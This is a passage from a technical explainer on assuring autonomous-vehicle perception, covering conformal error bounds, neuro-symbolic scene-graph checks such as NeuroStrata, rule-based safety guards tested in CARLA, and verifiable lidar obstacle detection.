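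Engineers can calibrate a separate error bound for each condition, much as Watson and colleagues separate bright and dark images. A 95% bound for fog needs at least 19 foggy examples. If one frame in 100 is foggy, collecting them takes about 1,900 labelled frames. A condition that occurs once in a million frames would require about 19 million.

### Reweighting the calibration errors

Under covariate shift, engineers can correct for conditions that are present in the calibration data but too rare there. They give each calibration error a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

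$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{road}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

and choose the bound by adding up weights, where the ordinary method counts errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration images are clear and 10 are foggy, that half the images on the road are foggy, and that every error in fog is larger than every error in clear air. Ordinary conformal prediction picks the 96th smallest error, which is the sixth smallest of the foggy ones. A new foggy error exceeds it with a probability of 5/11, so coverage on the road is only about 77%.

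The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a clear image and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a foggy one, so each group has a total weight of 50. The new image is also weighted, and the method treats its unknown error as infinitely large. If the new image is foggy, the total weight is 105, and the bound must cover 95% of it, or 99.75. When the weights are added in order from the smallest error to the largest, the sum reaches 99.75 only at the largest foggy error, which becomes the bound. Coverage is then 10/11 in fog and 100% in clear air, which averages slightly over 95%.

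If only one of the 100 calibration images were foggy, a foggy image would have a weight of 50. A new foggy image would bring the total weight to 150, but the calibration errors would account for only 100 of the 142.5 required. The method would then return an infinite bound, which places no limit on where the pedestrian could be. If no calibration images were foggy, the likelihood ratio for a foggy image would have a denominator of zero.

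Calculating the weights is also difficult, since nobody knows the probability of a camera image. Engineers can weight by something simpler, such as fog density, but this works only if images with the same density are otherwise alike in both datasets. It also corrects only for the conditions they measure, so an image of the fallen sofa on a clear day would receive the ordinary weight for clear weather.

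## NeuroStrata: symbolic layers inside the perception stack

A written rule can catch some errors that nobody has recorded, whereas a conformal bound needs recorded examples of the errors it covers. For example, if a detector places a pedestrian inside a parked van, at least one of the two detections is probably wrong, whatever the cause. Zheng and colleagues want to build such rules into the perception software. Their five-page NeuroStrata paper sets out a design and a research plan, not a finished system.

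### Three levels of perception

Zheng and colleagues want deterministic programs to make the decisions in perception and mission planning, using data from neural networks, so that tools such as model checkers and theorem provers become usable. A model checker explores every state a program can reach, and a theorem prover checks a proof about the program step by step.

NeuroStrata divides perception into three levels. The top level is a scene graph, which lists the objects around the car and the relations between them, such as "pedestrian crossing road".

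| Level | Contents | Example specification | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene graph | objects and their relations | pedestrians and vehicles do not overlap in space | model checking, theorem proving |
| Semantic map | road layout, drivable areas | lane boundaries agree with the map | testing, run-time monitors, analysis of how errors spread |
| Sensor fusion | combined lidar, camera and GPS data | fusion error within 0.1 metres | as for the semantic map |

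The paper promises "formal guarantees across all three levels of the hierarchy", but it proposes proofs only for the top level. The lower two levels, which supply the top level's data, contain neural networks. Testing or monitoring them can reveal violations but can't prove that none will occur.

As with a conformal error bound, the car can't check the 0.1-metre specification while driving. It can only check that its sensors agree, so if the camera and the lidar both place a pedestrian a metre too far to the left, the check won't detect the error.

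The car can check the no-overlap rule in every frame, but the rule isn't always true. A passenger climbing into a taxi overlaps with it, and so does a worker standing on the back of a lorry. The rule needs exceptions for such cases, and each exception will also make the check miss some real errors.

### Where the rules come from

Zheng and colleagues propose deriving many of the rules through specification mining, which extracts formal requirements from training data. They would use large language models to generate more crashes and unusual cases to cover situations missing from the data.

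In the next step, top-down synthesis, the software passes requirements from the top level down and builds components to meet them. Suppose a pedestrian walks 0.3 metres from a parked car. If the fused position of each is wrong by at most 0.1 metres, the gap in the scene graph is at least 0.1 metres, and the no-overlap rule holds. With errors of up to 0.2 metres each, the graph could show an overlap that doesn't exist. The top-level rule therefore sets a limit on sensor fusion error.

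Rules mined from data can inherit its gaps. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pedestrians crossing a road, all of them at crosswalks. The rule "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" fits all the data, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of crossings could still happen elsewhere. Uber's software in Tempe relied on almost the same assumption, which a mining program could rediscover and turn into a formal specification.

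In a more cautious follow-up from October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues treat generated specifications as hypotheses that people, tests and formal tools must check. They warn that a well-formed formula can still leave out an important exception.

Traffic law is another source of rules, but researchers have formalised little of it. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses a language model to help translate Virginia's driving code into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, next or eventually. Of the code's 207 sections, 114 apply to automated driving, and earlier researchers had written formulas by hand for only six. Having so few reference formulas makes it hard to check how many translations are right. Even a correct translation of "yield to pedestrians" would apply only after the car had recognised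 a pedestrian.

### Training a network to agree with a caption

The NeuroStrata paper reports one early result. A network learned to build scene graphs from videos by matching the graphs to temporal-logic descriptions, and it outperformed existing methods on three datasets. The paper gives no performance numbers, includes no driving safety test, and omits the reference to the full study because of anonymous peer review.

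That study is almost certainly *LASER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same three datasets and shares an author with NeuroStrata. In LASER, the network outputs possible facts about each part of a video, with a probability for each fact. GPT-4 translates the video's caption into a logical formula. A program then computes the probability that the facts satisfy the formula, and training adjusts the network to raise that probability, without needing labels for individual frames.

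Suppose the caption is "a pedestrian waits at the kerb, then steps into the road". The formula is

$$\Diamond(\text{kerb} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{road})$$

where ◇ means "at some point from now on". If the network gives "kerb" a probability of 0.9 in the first clip and "road" 0.8 in the second, and every other relevant fact a probability of 0, the formula holds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general, the program adds up the probabilities of all the possible scene graphs w that satisfy the formula ψ:

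$$\Pr(\psi) = \sum_{w\,\models\,\psi} \Pr(w)$$

n uncertain facts give 2ⁿ possible graphs, so the software approximates the sum from the few most likely ways of satisfying the formula.

None of the three datasets is about driving. OpenPVSG contains everyday videos, many filmed in kitchens or with a head-mounted camera. Something-Something shows people handling ordinary objects, and MUGEN contains clips from a platform game.

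| Test | LASER | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPVSG, recall in the top 20 guesses | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenPVSG, top 50 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| OpenPVSG, top 100 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Something-Something, expert-written formulas | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Something-Something, captions only | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MUGEN, 100 training clips | 46.0% | 52.0% |
| MUGEN, 1,000 training clips | 48.5% | 52.0% |
| MUGEN, 5,000 training clips | 59.6% | 54.4% |

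The OpenPVSG and MUGEN comparisons are with networks trained on direct labels. The paper doesn't state whether the recall scores are fractions or percentages. The Something-Something results are F1 scores, which combine missed and false facts into one number, with 1 as the best.

These results are more mixed than the summary in the NeuroStrata paper. LASER did worse than the comparison method in four of the eight rows, including the one for OpenPVSG's top 20 guesses. Its 5.2-point lead on MUGEN is smaller than the reported variation in its accuracy (±9.7 points). Still, the network learned from far less detailed labels than its directly supervised competitors did.

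A further experiment on Something-Something supports the idea that rules can help in training. The training included a penalty for graphs that broke common-sense rules, such as "a rigid object is not fluid". Adding this penalty to the basic method left the F1 score at 0.31, but adding it to a version that also used the timing of events raised the score from 0.58 to 0.77. The penalty only discourages violations on the training videos, so the network may still output a graph that breaks the rules when given an unfamiliar video.

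For OpenPVSG, LASER also receives the boxes around the objects as input, so the test can't show whether it would overlook a pedestrian. It keeps only the ten largest objects in each image, and a child far down a busy street would rarely be among them. Keeping more is hard because of the number of pairs to consider. A street scene with 50 objects has 2,450 ordered pairs, each with several possible relations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this problem limits the method to short videos with captions.

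In *ESCA*, Huang, Keoliya and colleagues (2025) trained a successor on more than 87,000 short videos. The new model supplies scene graphs to AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments. The researchers traced up to 69% of the agents' failures to perception errors, and the scene graphs reduced those errors. Separate neural networks still have to find the objects before the model can describe them.

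The closest system to a working NeuroStrata comes from Zheng's own group and selects landing sites for drones. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (Qian, Deng and Yao, 2025) describes how language models draft the safety rules before the flight and people refine them. The drone then applies these rules to a probabilistic scene graph. According to *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), the system successfully assessed 61 of 72 simulated landing scenarios, compared with 37 to 57 for four other methods. This is good evidence that explicit rules can improve decisions, but the 11 failures show that the rules don't make those decisions reliable.

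### Comparing the scene graphs of two sensors

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, build a separate scene graph for each sensor. The software checks each graph against common-sense and physical knowledge, and checks the graphs against each other. It uses the results to decide how much weight to give each detection when it combines the sensor data. Pajic also co-wrote the NeuroStrata paper.

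Their test case is an attack that moves a lidar detection directly away from the car, along the camera's line of sight. A box twice as far away, twice as wide and twice as high covers the same part of the camera image, so the two sensors still seem to agree. The attacker can shift the detection by more than 40 metres while the IoU between the camera's box and the lidar's box, projected into the image, stays above 0.9.

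Hallyburton and Pajic describe a scene from the CARLA simulator with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck. A general-purpose model for images and text builds the camera's graph, and fixed geometric rules build the lidar's graph from its boxes. When the attacker moves the van, its relation to the truck differs between the two graphs, which exposes the attack. The camera's box alone could not have exposed it because the box contains no distance, but the model inferred from the rest of the image which vehicle was in front.

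The NeuroStrata paper also looks at other scenes, but reports neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Its relations are coarse, such as "in front of" or "near". If the van is 30 metres away and the truck 80, moving the van to 45 metres leaves it in front of the truck, and the graphs may still match. The case study doesn't cover the check against common-sense knowledge, and the paper leaves checks over time for later. It also warns that noisy data can produce incomplete graphs and wrong conclusions.

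### A vanishing pedestrian and an overturned lorry

In a car that processes ten frames a second, the detector might miss a pedestrian in one frame, or mistake an overturned lorry for open road in every frame.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the road | crossing | crossing | crossing |
| Pedestrian in the scene graph | crossing | absent | crossing |
| Lorry on the road | blocks the lane | blocks the lane | blocks the lane |
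| Lorry in the scene graph | open road | open road | open road |

A persistence rule catches the first error. In temporal logic it could be

$$\Box\big(\text{clear}(p) \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{seen}(p)\big)$$

where □ means "always", ○ means "in the next frame", and clear(p) means that pedestrian p is well inside the image with nothing about to hide her. At walking pace she moves about 14 centimetres between frames, so she can't have left. The scene graph breaks the rule in frame 2, and the software can keep her near her last position. The rule doesn't identify which frame is wrong, however. If the detector had imagined a pedestrian in frame 1 and corrected itself in frame 2, the same alarm would have followed.

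The lorry breaks none of these rules. The lane lies where the map puts it. The graph contains no lorry, so nothing overlaps with a pedestrian and nothing disappears between frames. Suppose engineers have proved that the planner never chooses a path through an object in a consistent scene graph:

$$\forall G:\ C(G) \Rightarrow S(\pi(G),\,G)$$

Here C(G) means that the graph G obeys all the rules, π(G) is the planned path, and S means that the path hits none of the listed objects. The theorem holds even when the car drives into the lorry, because G does not list the lorry. Passenger safety requires S(π(G), W), where W is the set of objects actually on the road. That follows only if G includes every object in W that the path would hit.

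Logic can therefore expose contradictions between symbols, but a proof about symbols protects the car only if the symbols match the actual scene. This assumption is much the same as the requirement that nobody could formalise for the detector, that it finds everything that is there. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper, writing that if a pedestrian is missing from the scene graph, later reasoning may be "formally correct with respect to a world model that is wrong".

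Catching contradictions is still quite useful. In Tempe, a rule that objects keep their class would have triggered an alarm at the first change of class, when full braking could still have prevented the collision. But the classes assigned to distant objects probably change often, so a car that braked hard at every such alarm would be impractical.

### What other sensors and mined rules can add

The best reply to the lorry example is that a car has more than one sensor. Lidar would return points from the lorry well above the road surface. A rule that open road contains no solid points between 0.3 and 3 metres above it would expose the conflict with the camera. The rule doesn't need a network to recognise the lorry, and it would also catch the sofa on the motorway. But spray and exhaust steam can also return lidar points, so the car would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

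A second sensor helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. If the camera and the lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 independently, both miss one in a million. If a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss, such as heavy snow, both miss at least one in 10,000. Zheng and colleagues list consistency between several sensors among the problems that still need a theory.

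Rules mined from recorded traffic might also help. Drivers rarely swerve around empty road, so a car that detects others swerving where its graph shows nothing could treat the graph as incomplete. This works only when there is traffic ahead. A language model asked for unusual crashes might also suggest an overturned lorry, and a test would then reveal the detector's error before the car went into service. The engineers would still have to correct the detector, and the next obstacle may be one that the model didn't suggest.

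### Changing the rules while driving

NeuroStrata is also meant to adapt on the road. The software would check fused sensor data against the semantic map and pass updates up to the scene graph. It would revise the graph's programs to fit what the car encounters, using program induction, which searches for a program that reproduces a set of examples.

A proof about the original program remains true after such a revision, but it doesn't cover the new program. Suppose engineers proved that the car never ignores a missing pedestrian for more than one frame. On a street where many people step behind parked cars, this rule raises constant alarms, so the software relaxes it to five frames. The graph then looks more consistent because the rule is weaker. At 13 metres per second, about 30 miles an hour, the car now travels 6.5 metres before it reacts, instead of 1.3.

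A car on the road has no correct labels to compare its detections against, so it has no way to determine whether a bad rule or a bad detection caused an alarm. Zheng and colleagues write that the system will comply with its formal specifications as it adapts. But they also describe it as "adapting specifications as needed", and compliance is a weaker guarantee if the system can change the specifications.

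One solution is to prove a family of programs safe in advance. If the proof covers every limit up to two frames, the software can choose one or two but not five. This keeps the guarantee but rules out the most useful adaptations, such as adding a rule for a new kind of obstacle. The car would need a new proof before using that rule, and the verifier may take longer than the situation allows. The 2025 paper lists real-time performance as a challenge and proposes faster run-time checks, but has no results so far.

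Zheng and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on a safeguard outside the adaptive software. A monitor checks the complex system and, when a safety condition fails, hands control to a simple, verified controller, such as one that brakes. As long as that controller stays the same, its proof remains valid however the rest of the system changes. They add that a revised component may need only a local check if it still meets its agreed interface, while a change to the interface itself can invalidate several later claims. But the monitor can respond only to the information it receives. If it uses the same scene graph as the planner, nothing would trigger braking for the lorry, so it would need separate evidence, such as the raw lidar points.

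## A rule-based guard tested on unfamiliar scenes

Rules can also sit outside the neural network and act only on its final command. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guard and tests it in the CARLA simulator. The guard checks each command before it reaches the throttle, brake and steering, and replaces any that breaks a rule with the nearest command that follows them all. The network, TransFuser v6, turns camera, lidar and radar data directly into a planned path and a driving command. The guard adds rules without changing the network's weights. It has results on scenes that differ from the network's training data, whereas NeuroStrata's symbolic scene graphs are still mostly a plan.

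### From five rules to one command

Besides its command, TransFuser v6 outputs object detections, an overhead map of the scene and the waypoints of its planned path. The guard combines these with radar returns, which give an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the car. Five rules turn this information into limits.

| Rule | Effect on the command |
|---|---|
| Obstacle on the planned path | blocks acceleration, then brakes if the gap is too short |
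| Speed limit | reduces the throttle, then brakes mildly if necessary |
| Red light | brakes to a stop if the car can't safely continue |
| Pedestrian in the path or about to enter it | brakes early to yield |
| Steering | allows less steering at higher speeds |

The guard represents a command by two numbers. The first, u, runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the second, s, is the steering. For a red light at distance d, the guard computes the highest speed from which the car could still stop, then compares it with the current speed v:

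$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2ad}, \qquad u \leq \frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v}{c}$$

Here a is the braking rate and c sets how strongly the limit reacts. Suppose a is 6 m/s², c is 5 m/s and the car is travelling at 15 m/s. At 30 metres from the light, v_stop is 19 m/s and u can be at most 0.8. At 12 metres, v_stop is 12 m/s and u can be at most −0.6, so the car must brake with at least 60% strength. The limit is weaker if the network is unsure that the light is red.

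Together, the limits define a set C of allowed commands. The guard projects the network's proposal x₀ onto this set, which means that it picks the allowed command closest to x₀:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in C}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2$$

Each rule limits either u or s, never a combination, so the projection cuts each number back to its limit. If the network proposes u = 0.5 and s = 0.2, and the strictest limits are −0.6 for u and 0.4 for s, the car brakes at −0.6 and steers as proposed. An engineer can trace every change to a particular rule. But the guard can never make the car accelerate or steer more than the network proposed.

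### The stopping distance

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues adapted the rule for obstacles from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. A car that is boxed in on a motorway can't prevent others from hitting it, so RSS is only meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

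The first rule requires a gap long enough to stop in, even if the car in front brakes hard. For an obstacle that is stationary or moving away, the guard uses

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2a_{\text{obs}}} + v\,\delta$$

where v_obs is the obstacle's speed, a_obs is its braking rate and δ is the delay before the car's own brakes act. At 15 m/s, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, a stationary obstacle needs a gap of 18.75 + 4.5 = 23.25 metres. The original RSS formula also allows for the car speeding up during the delay. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², the gap becomes 24.9 metres.

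The safe gap behind a car travelling at 15 m/s depends on how hard that car might brake. The gap is 4.5 metres if the car brakes at 6 m/s², 9.2 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², and 23.25 metres if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as this maximum braking rate. A cautious value makes the safety proof apply in more situations, but it also makes the following car stay so far back that it obstructs traffic.

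The RSS proof works by induction. A collision can't happen while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, and it brakes until the gap is safe again or it stops. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked proof of this part of RSS. The result assumes that the front car never brakes harder than expected and that the rear car measures the gap correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and recommend at least two independent systems that can each detect any object.

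Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call their guard's corrections safe by construction, provided that perception reports the hazard correctly, but they don't prove a comparable theorem. Even with perfect perception, the argument has a gap. At 15 m/s and 18.75 metres from a red light, v_stop equals the car's speed, so the limit on u is 0. The car may then coast when it must start braking at 6 m/s² to stop in time. The guard adds a buffer to the distance, which may make up for this, but the paper doesn't prove that the buffer is always large enough.

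Perception errors are a bigger problem. Suppose that perception reports a stationary obstacle at 30 metres when it is really at 20. Since 30 is more than 23.25, the rule is satisfied and the car drives on, although even if it braked at once, it would hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. If perception keeps overstating the distance by 10 metres, the rule becomes active when the obstacle is really 13.25 metres away, and the car hits it at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. If perception doesn't report the obstacle at all, the rule has no distance to check.

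### Radar for objects without a class

The guard looks for obstacles in two ways. One starts from the detector's classified boxes and uses radar to add their speeds. The other uses radar alone and treats any solid object as an obstacle, whatever its class. The detector may have no class for the fallen sofa, but the sofa still reflects radar. The guard computes a limit from each method and applies the stricter one.

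A car that braked for every radar return would stop for parked cars and lamp posts, so the guard ignores anything outside a corridor around the planned path. The guard therefore depends on the network's own waypoints. The corridor narrows when the waypoints swerve to one side, because the network is then presumably steering around something. If the swerve is too small, or the car doesn't follow its waypoints closely, the guard could ignore an object that the car is about to hit.

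In Tempe, such a rule would probably have slowed the car but not prevented the crash. Uber's software placed the pedestrian partly in the car's lane only 1.5 seconds before the crash, when she was about 29 metres away. At 44 mph, and with the braking figures above, the car would have needed 38 metres to stop, so it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph instead of 39. The guard's pedestrian rule can brake earlier, when someone is about to enter the car's path, but only if the detector recognises a pedestrian, which Uber's software never did.

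Radar measures speed only along the line of sight, so it reveals little about whether a person beside the road is walking towards the car's path. On real roads, manhole covers and bridges can return strong echoes, while a cardboard box may return hardly any. The tests were simulated and do not measure how often strong echoes from harmless objects would cause needless braking.

### Matched routes in Fail2Drive

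Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used the benchmark from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026). It consists of 200 short routes in CARLA, arranged in 100 matched pairs. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA hazard. The other has the same road and traffic but an unfamiliar version of the hazard, such as a crocodile crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The difference in score within a pair therefore measures the effect of the changed hazard, not the difficulty of the road.

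Some pairs change more than the appearance of the hazard. In one type of scene, obstacles block both lanes and the car has to stop and wait, a situation that is rare in standard CARLA training data. In another, the unfamiliar object is harmless, such as roadworks in a neighbouring lane, and the car should drive on. The benchmark therefore mixes covariate shift with new kinds of objects and situations that need a new response.

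Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned drivers, and their success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on unfamiliar routes. The four best drivers had nearly perfect scores but scored 0 when a wall blocked the road. Most of the walls carried a printed photograph of a road. One of the four, an earlier TransFuser model, uses lidar as well as a camera, yet it failed to react to the wall. In other scenes, a large obstacle was plainly visible in the lidar data, but the same model returned no bounding box for it.

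Better perception alone would not solve the problem. When trucks blocked the road, the TransFuser model detected a vehicle but still planned to drive on at full speed. Another of the seven drivers receives the true position of every object from the simulator, yet its combined score fell by 25%. A guard can help in these cases because the obstacle information is available but the network fails to act on it.

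### Fewer collisions and more delay

The guard made TransFuser v6 considerably more successful on unfamiliar routes and slightly worse on familiar ones. The success rate is the share of runs completed without a serious fault. The driving score is progress along the route, reduced for each infraction.

| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
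| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

The paper's claim of a 15% higher success rate is a relative figure; the absolute increase is 10.6 percentage points. The unguarded results come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while the guarded ones come from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' own runs. They attribute the whole difference to the guard, but some of it could come from different machines or from chance. Running the unguarded network on the same computers would help show how much of the difference the guard caused.

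The collision figures improved in every category, while the car drove too slowly more often:

| Share of routes with | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| a collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| a collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| a minimum-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The paper's other headline claim, "up to 53%" fewer collisions, refers only to collisions with pedestrians. With three runs on each of the 100 unfamiliar routes, it corresponds to such collisions in 19 runs without the guard and 9 with it. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give no margin of error, and a difference of 10 runs is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The increase in successful runs, from 212 to 244, is harder to explain by chance.

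They also report that the guard nearly halves the drop in harmonic mean between familiar and unfamiliar routes, from 18.4% to 9.8%. Part of this improvement comes from the guarded car doing worse on the familiar routes. If its score there had stayed at 91.7, the drop would have been 12.1%.

Every intervention delays the car, because the guard can only slow it down. The share of runs that timed out rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. At least 73% of the guarded runs must have counted as successful despite a minimum-speed infraction, so slow driving has little effect on the success rate. The driving score hardly changed because it penalises both collisions and stalled routes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. That is reasonable, since a pedestrian's life matters more than arriving on time, but a car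 that stops unexpectedly on a fast road can also cause a crash.

The guard's effect on familiar roads matters because most driving is familiar. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark whose scenarios are familiar to TransFuser v6, the guard reduced the model's success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. With that 4.2-point loss on familiar hazards and a 10.6-point gain on unfamiliar ones, the guard would raise a fleet's overall success rate only if more than about 28% of hazards were unfamiliar. With the 1-point loss measured on Fail2Drive, the threshold would be about 9%. Both thresholds weight timeouts and collisions equally, so a company that cares more about collisions could accept the guard at a much lower share of unfamiliar hazards.

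### Stopped in the oncoming lane

In one failure that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe, the network plans a path into the oncoming lane. The guard rejects every command that would take the car forward and stops it there. In the simulation, this produced a timeout instead of a collision. The guard can't steer the car back into its own lane or accelerate to complete the manoeuvre, because it can't add a path that the planner didn't generate.

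On a real road, stopping protects the car only if the oncoming driver also reacts. For an approaching vehicle, the guard uses the closing speed in the stopping formula instead of the car's own speed. If the car travels at 15 m/s and the other vehicle at 10 m/s, the closing speed is 25 m/s and the required gap is 59.6 metres. The car stops after 2.8 seconds and 23.25 metres. In that time the other vehicle covers 28 metres, which leaves a gap of 8.3 metres. If the other driver doesn't brake, the vehicles collide less than a second later. The RSS safe distance for cars travelling in opposite directions explicitly assumes that both brake.

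### A lidar detector with a proved range

Other guards deal more directly with errors in perception, though the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes the combination of safety guarantees with perception uncertainty as an open challenge. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, add a second obstacle detector that involves no machine learning. It uses geometry to separate lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derives a condition under which this must succeed. The detector finds every obstacle of height y at distance x if

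$$y \geq kx + b$$

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Suppose that k is 0.01 and b is 0.3 metres. The detector is then guaranteed to find an obstacle half a metre high at up to 20 metres. With the braking figures used above, a car can stop within 20 metres from a speed of 13.8 m/s, or about 50 km/h. Below that speed it can always stop for such an obstacle, provided the obstacle stands still. An object less than 0.3 metres high has no guarantee at any distance.

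Height and distance have a clear meaning, so this theorem avoids the specification problem that makes proofs about camera networks difficult. But the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. An earlier design, *Perception Simplex* (2022), brakes to a full stop whenever the learned system misses a critical obstacle, even one in another lane.

To reduce unnecessary braking, Bansal and colleagues let the guard use the driving network's lane boundaries. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane. They prove that a missed obstacle alone still can't cause a crash. The proof assumes that the sensors work, that the lane boundaries are correct and that obstacles don't move, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

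Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway, so using them in the guard adds only marginal risk. The added risk depends on how often lane errors cause crashes by themselves and how often they make the guard miss an obstacle. Suppose the first happens 10% of the time and the second 50%, and the car always hits an obstacle that both the network and the guard miss. When the network misses an obstacle and also gets the lane wrong, the car then crashes 10% of the time with the earlier design and 55% with the new one. The two errors could easily occur together, because one network supplies both the obstacles and the lanes in their CARLA tests, and fog can disrupt both.

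### Acting on the worst plausible distance

A guard can also allow for errors in the reported distance. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use recorded errors to estimate which true states could have produced a reading. The car acts as though the most dangerous of these states were the true one. If perception reports 30 metres and the true distance could be anything from 20 to 32, the car would brake as though the obstacle were 20 metres away. This would correct the error in the earlier example. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe as long as the estimated set always contains the true state and the controller would be safe with perfect perception.

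Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle, using a YOLO detector and a lane-detection network. Without the correction, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of 54 scenarios with varying weather, roads and controllers. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45, and these trips took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The estimated sets contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data. In each of the 12 remaining failures, they found readings for which the set did not contain the true state, so the theorem did not apply.

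The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to limit how often its set of possible states omits the true one, and it allows an action only if that action is safe for every state in the set. As with other bounds based on recorded errors, neither method covers conditions missing from the recordings, such as thicker fog.
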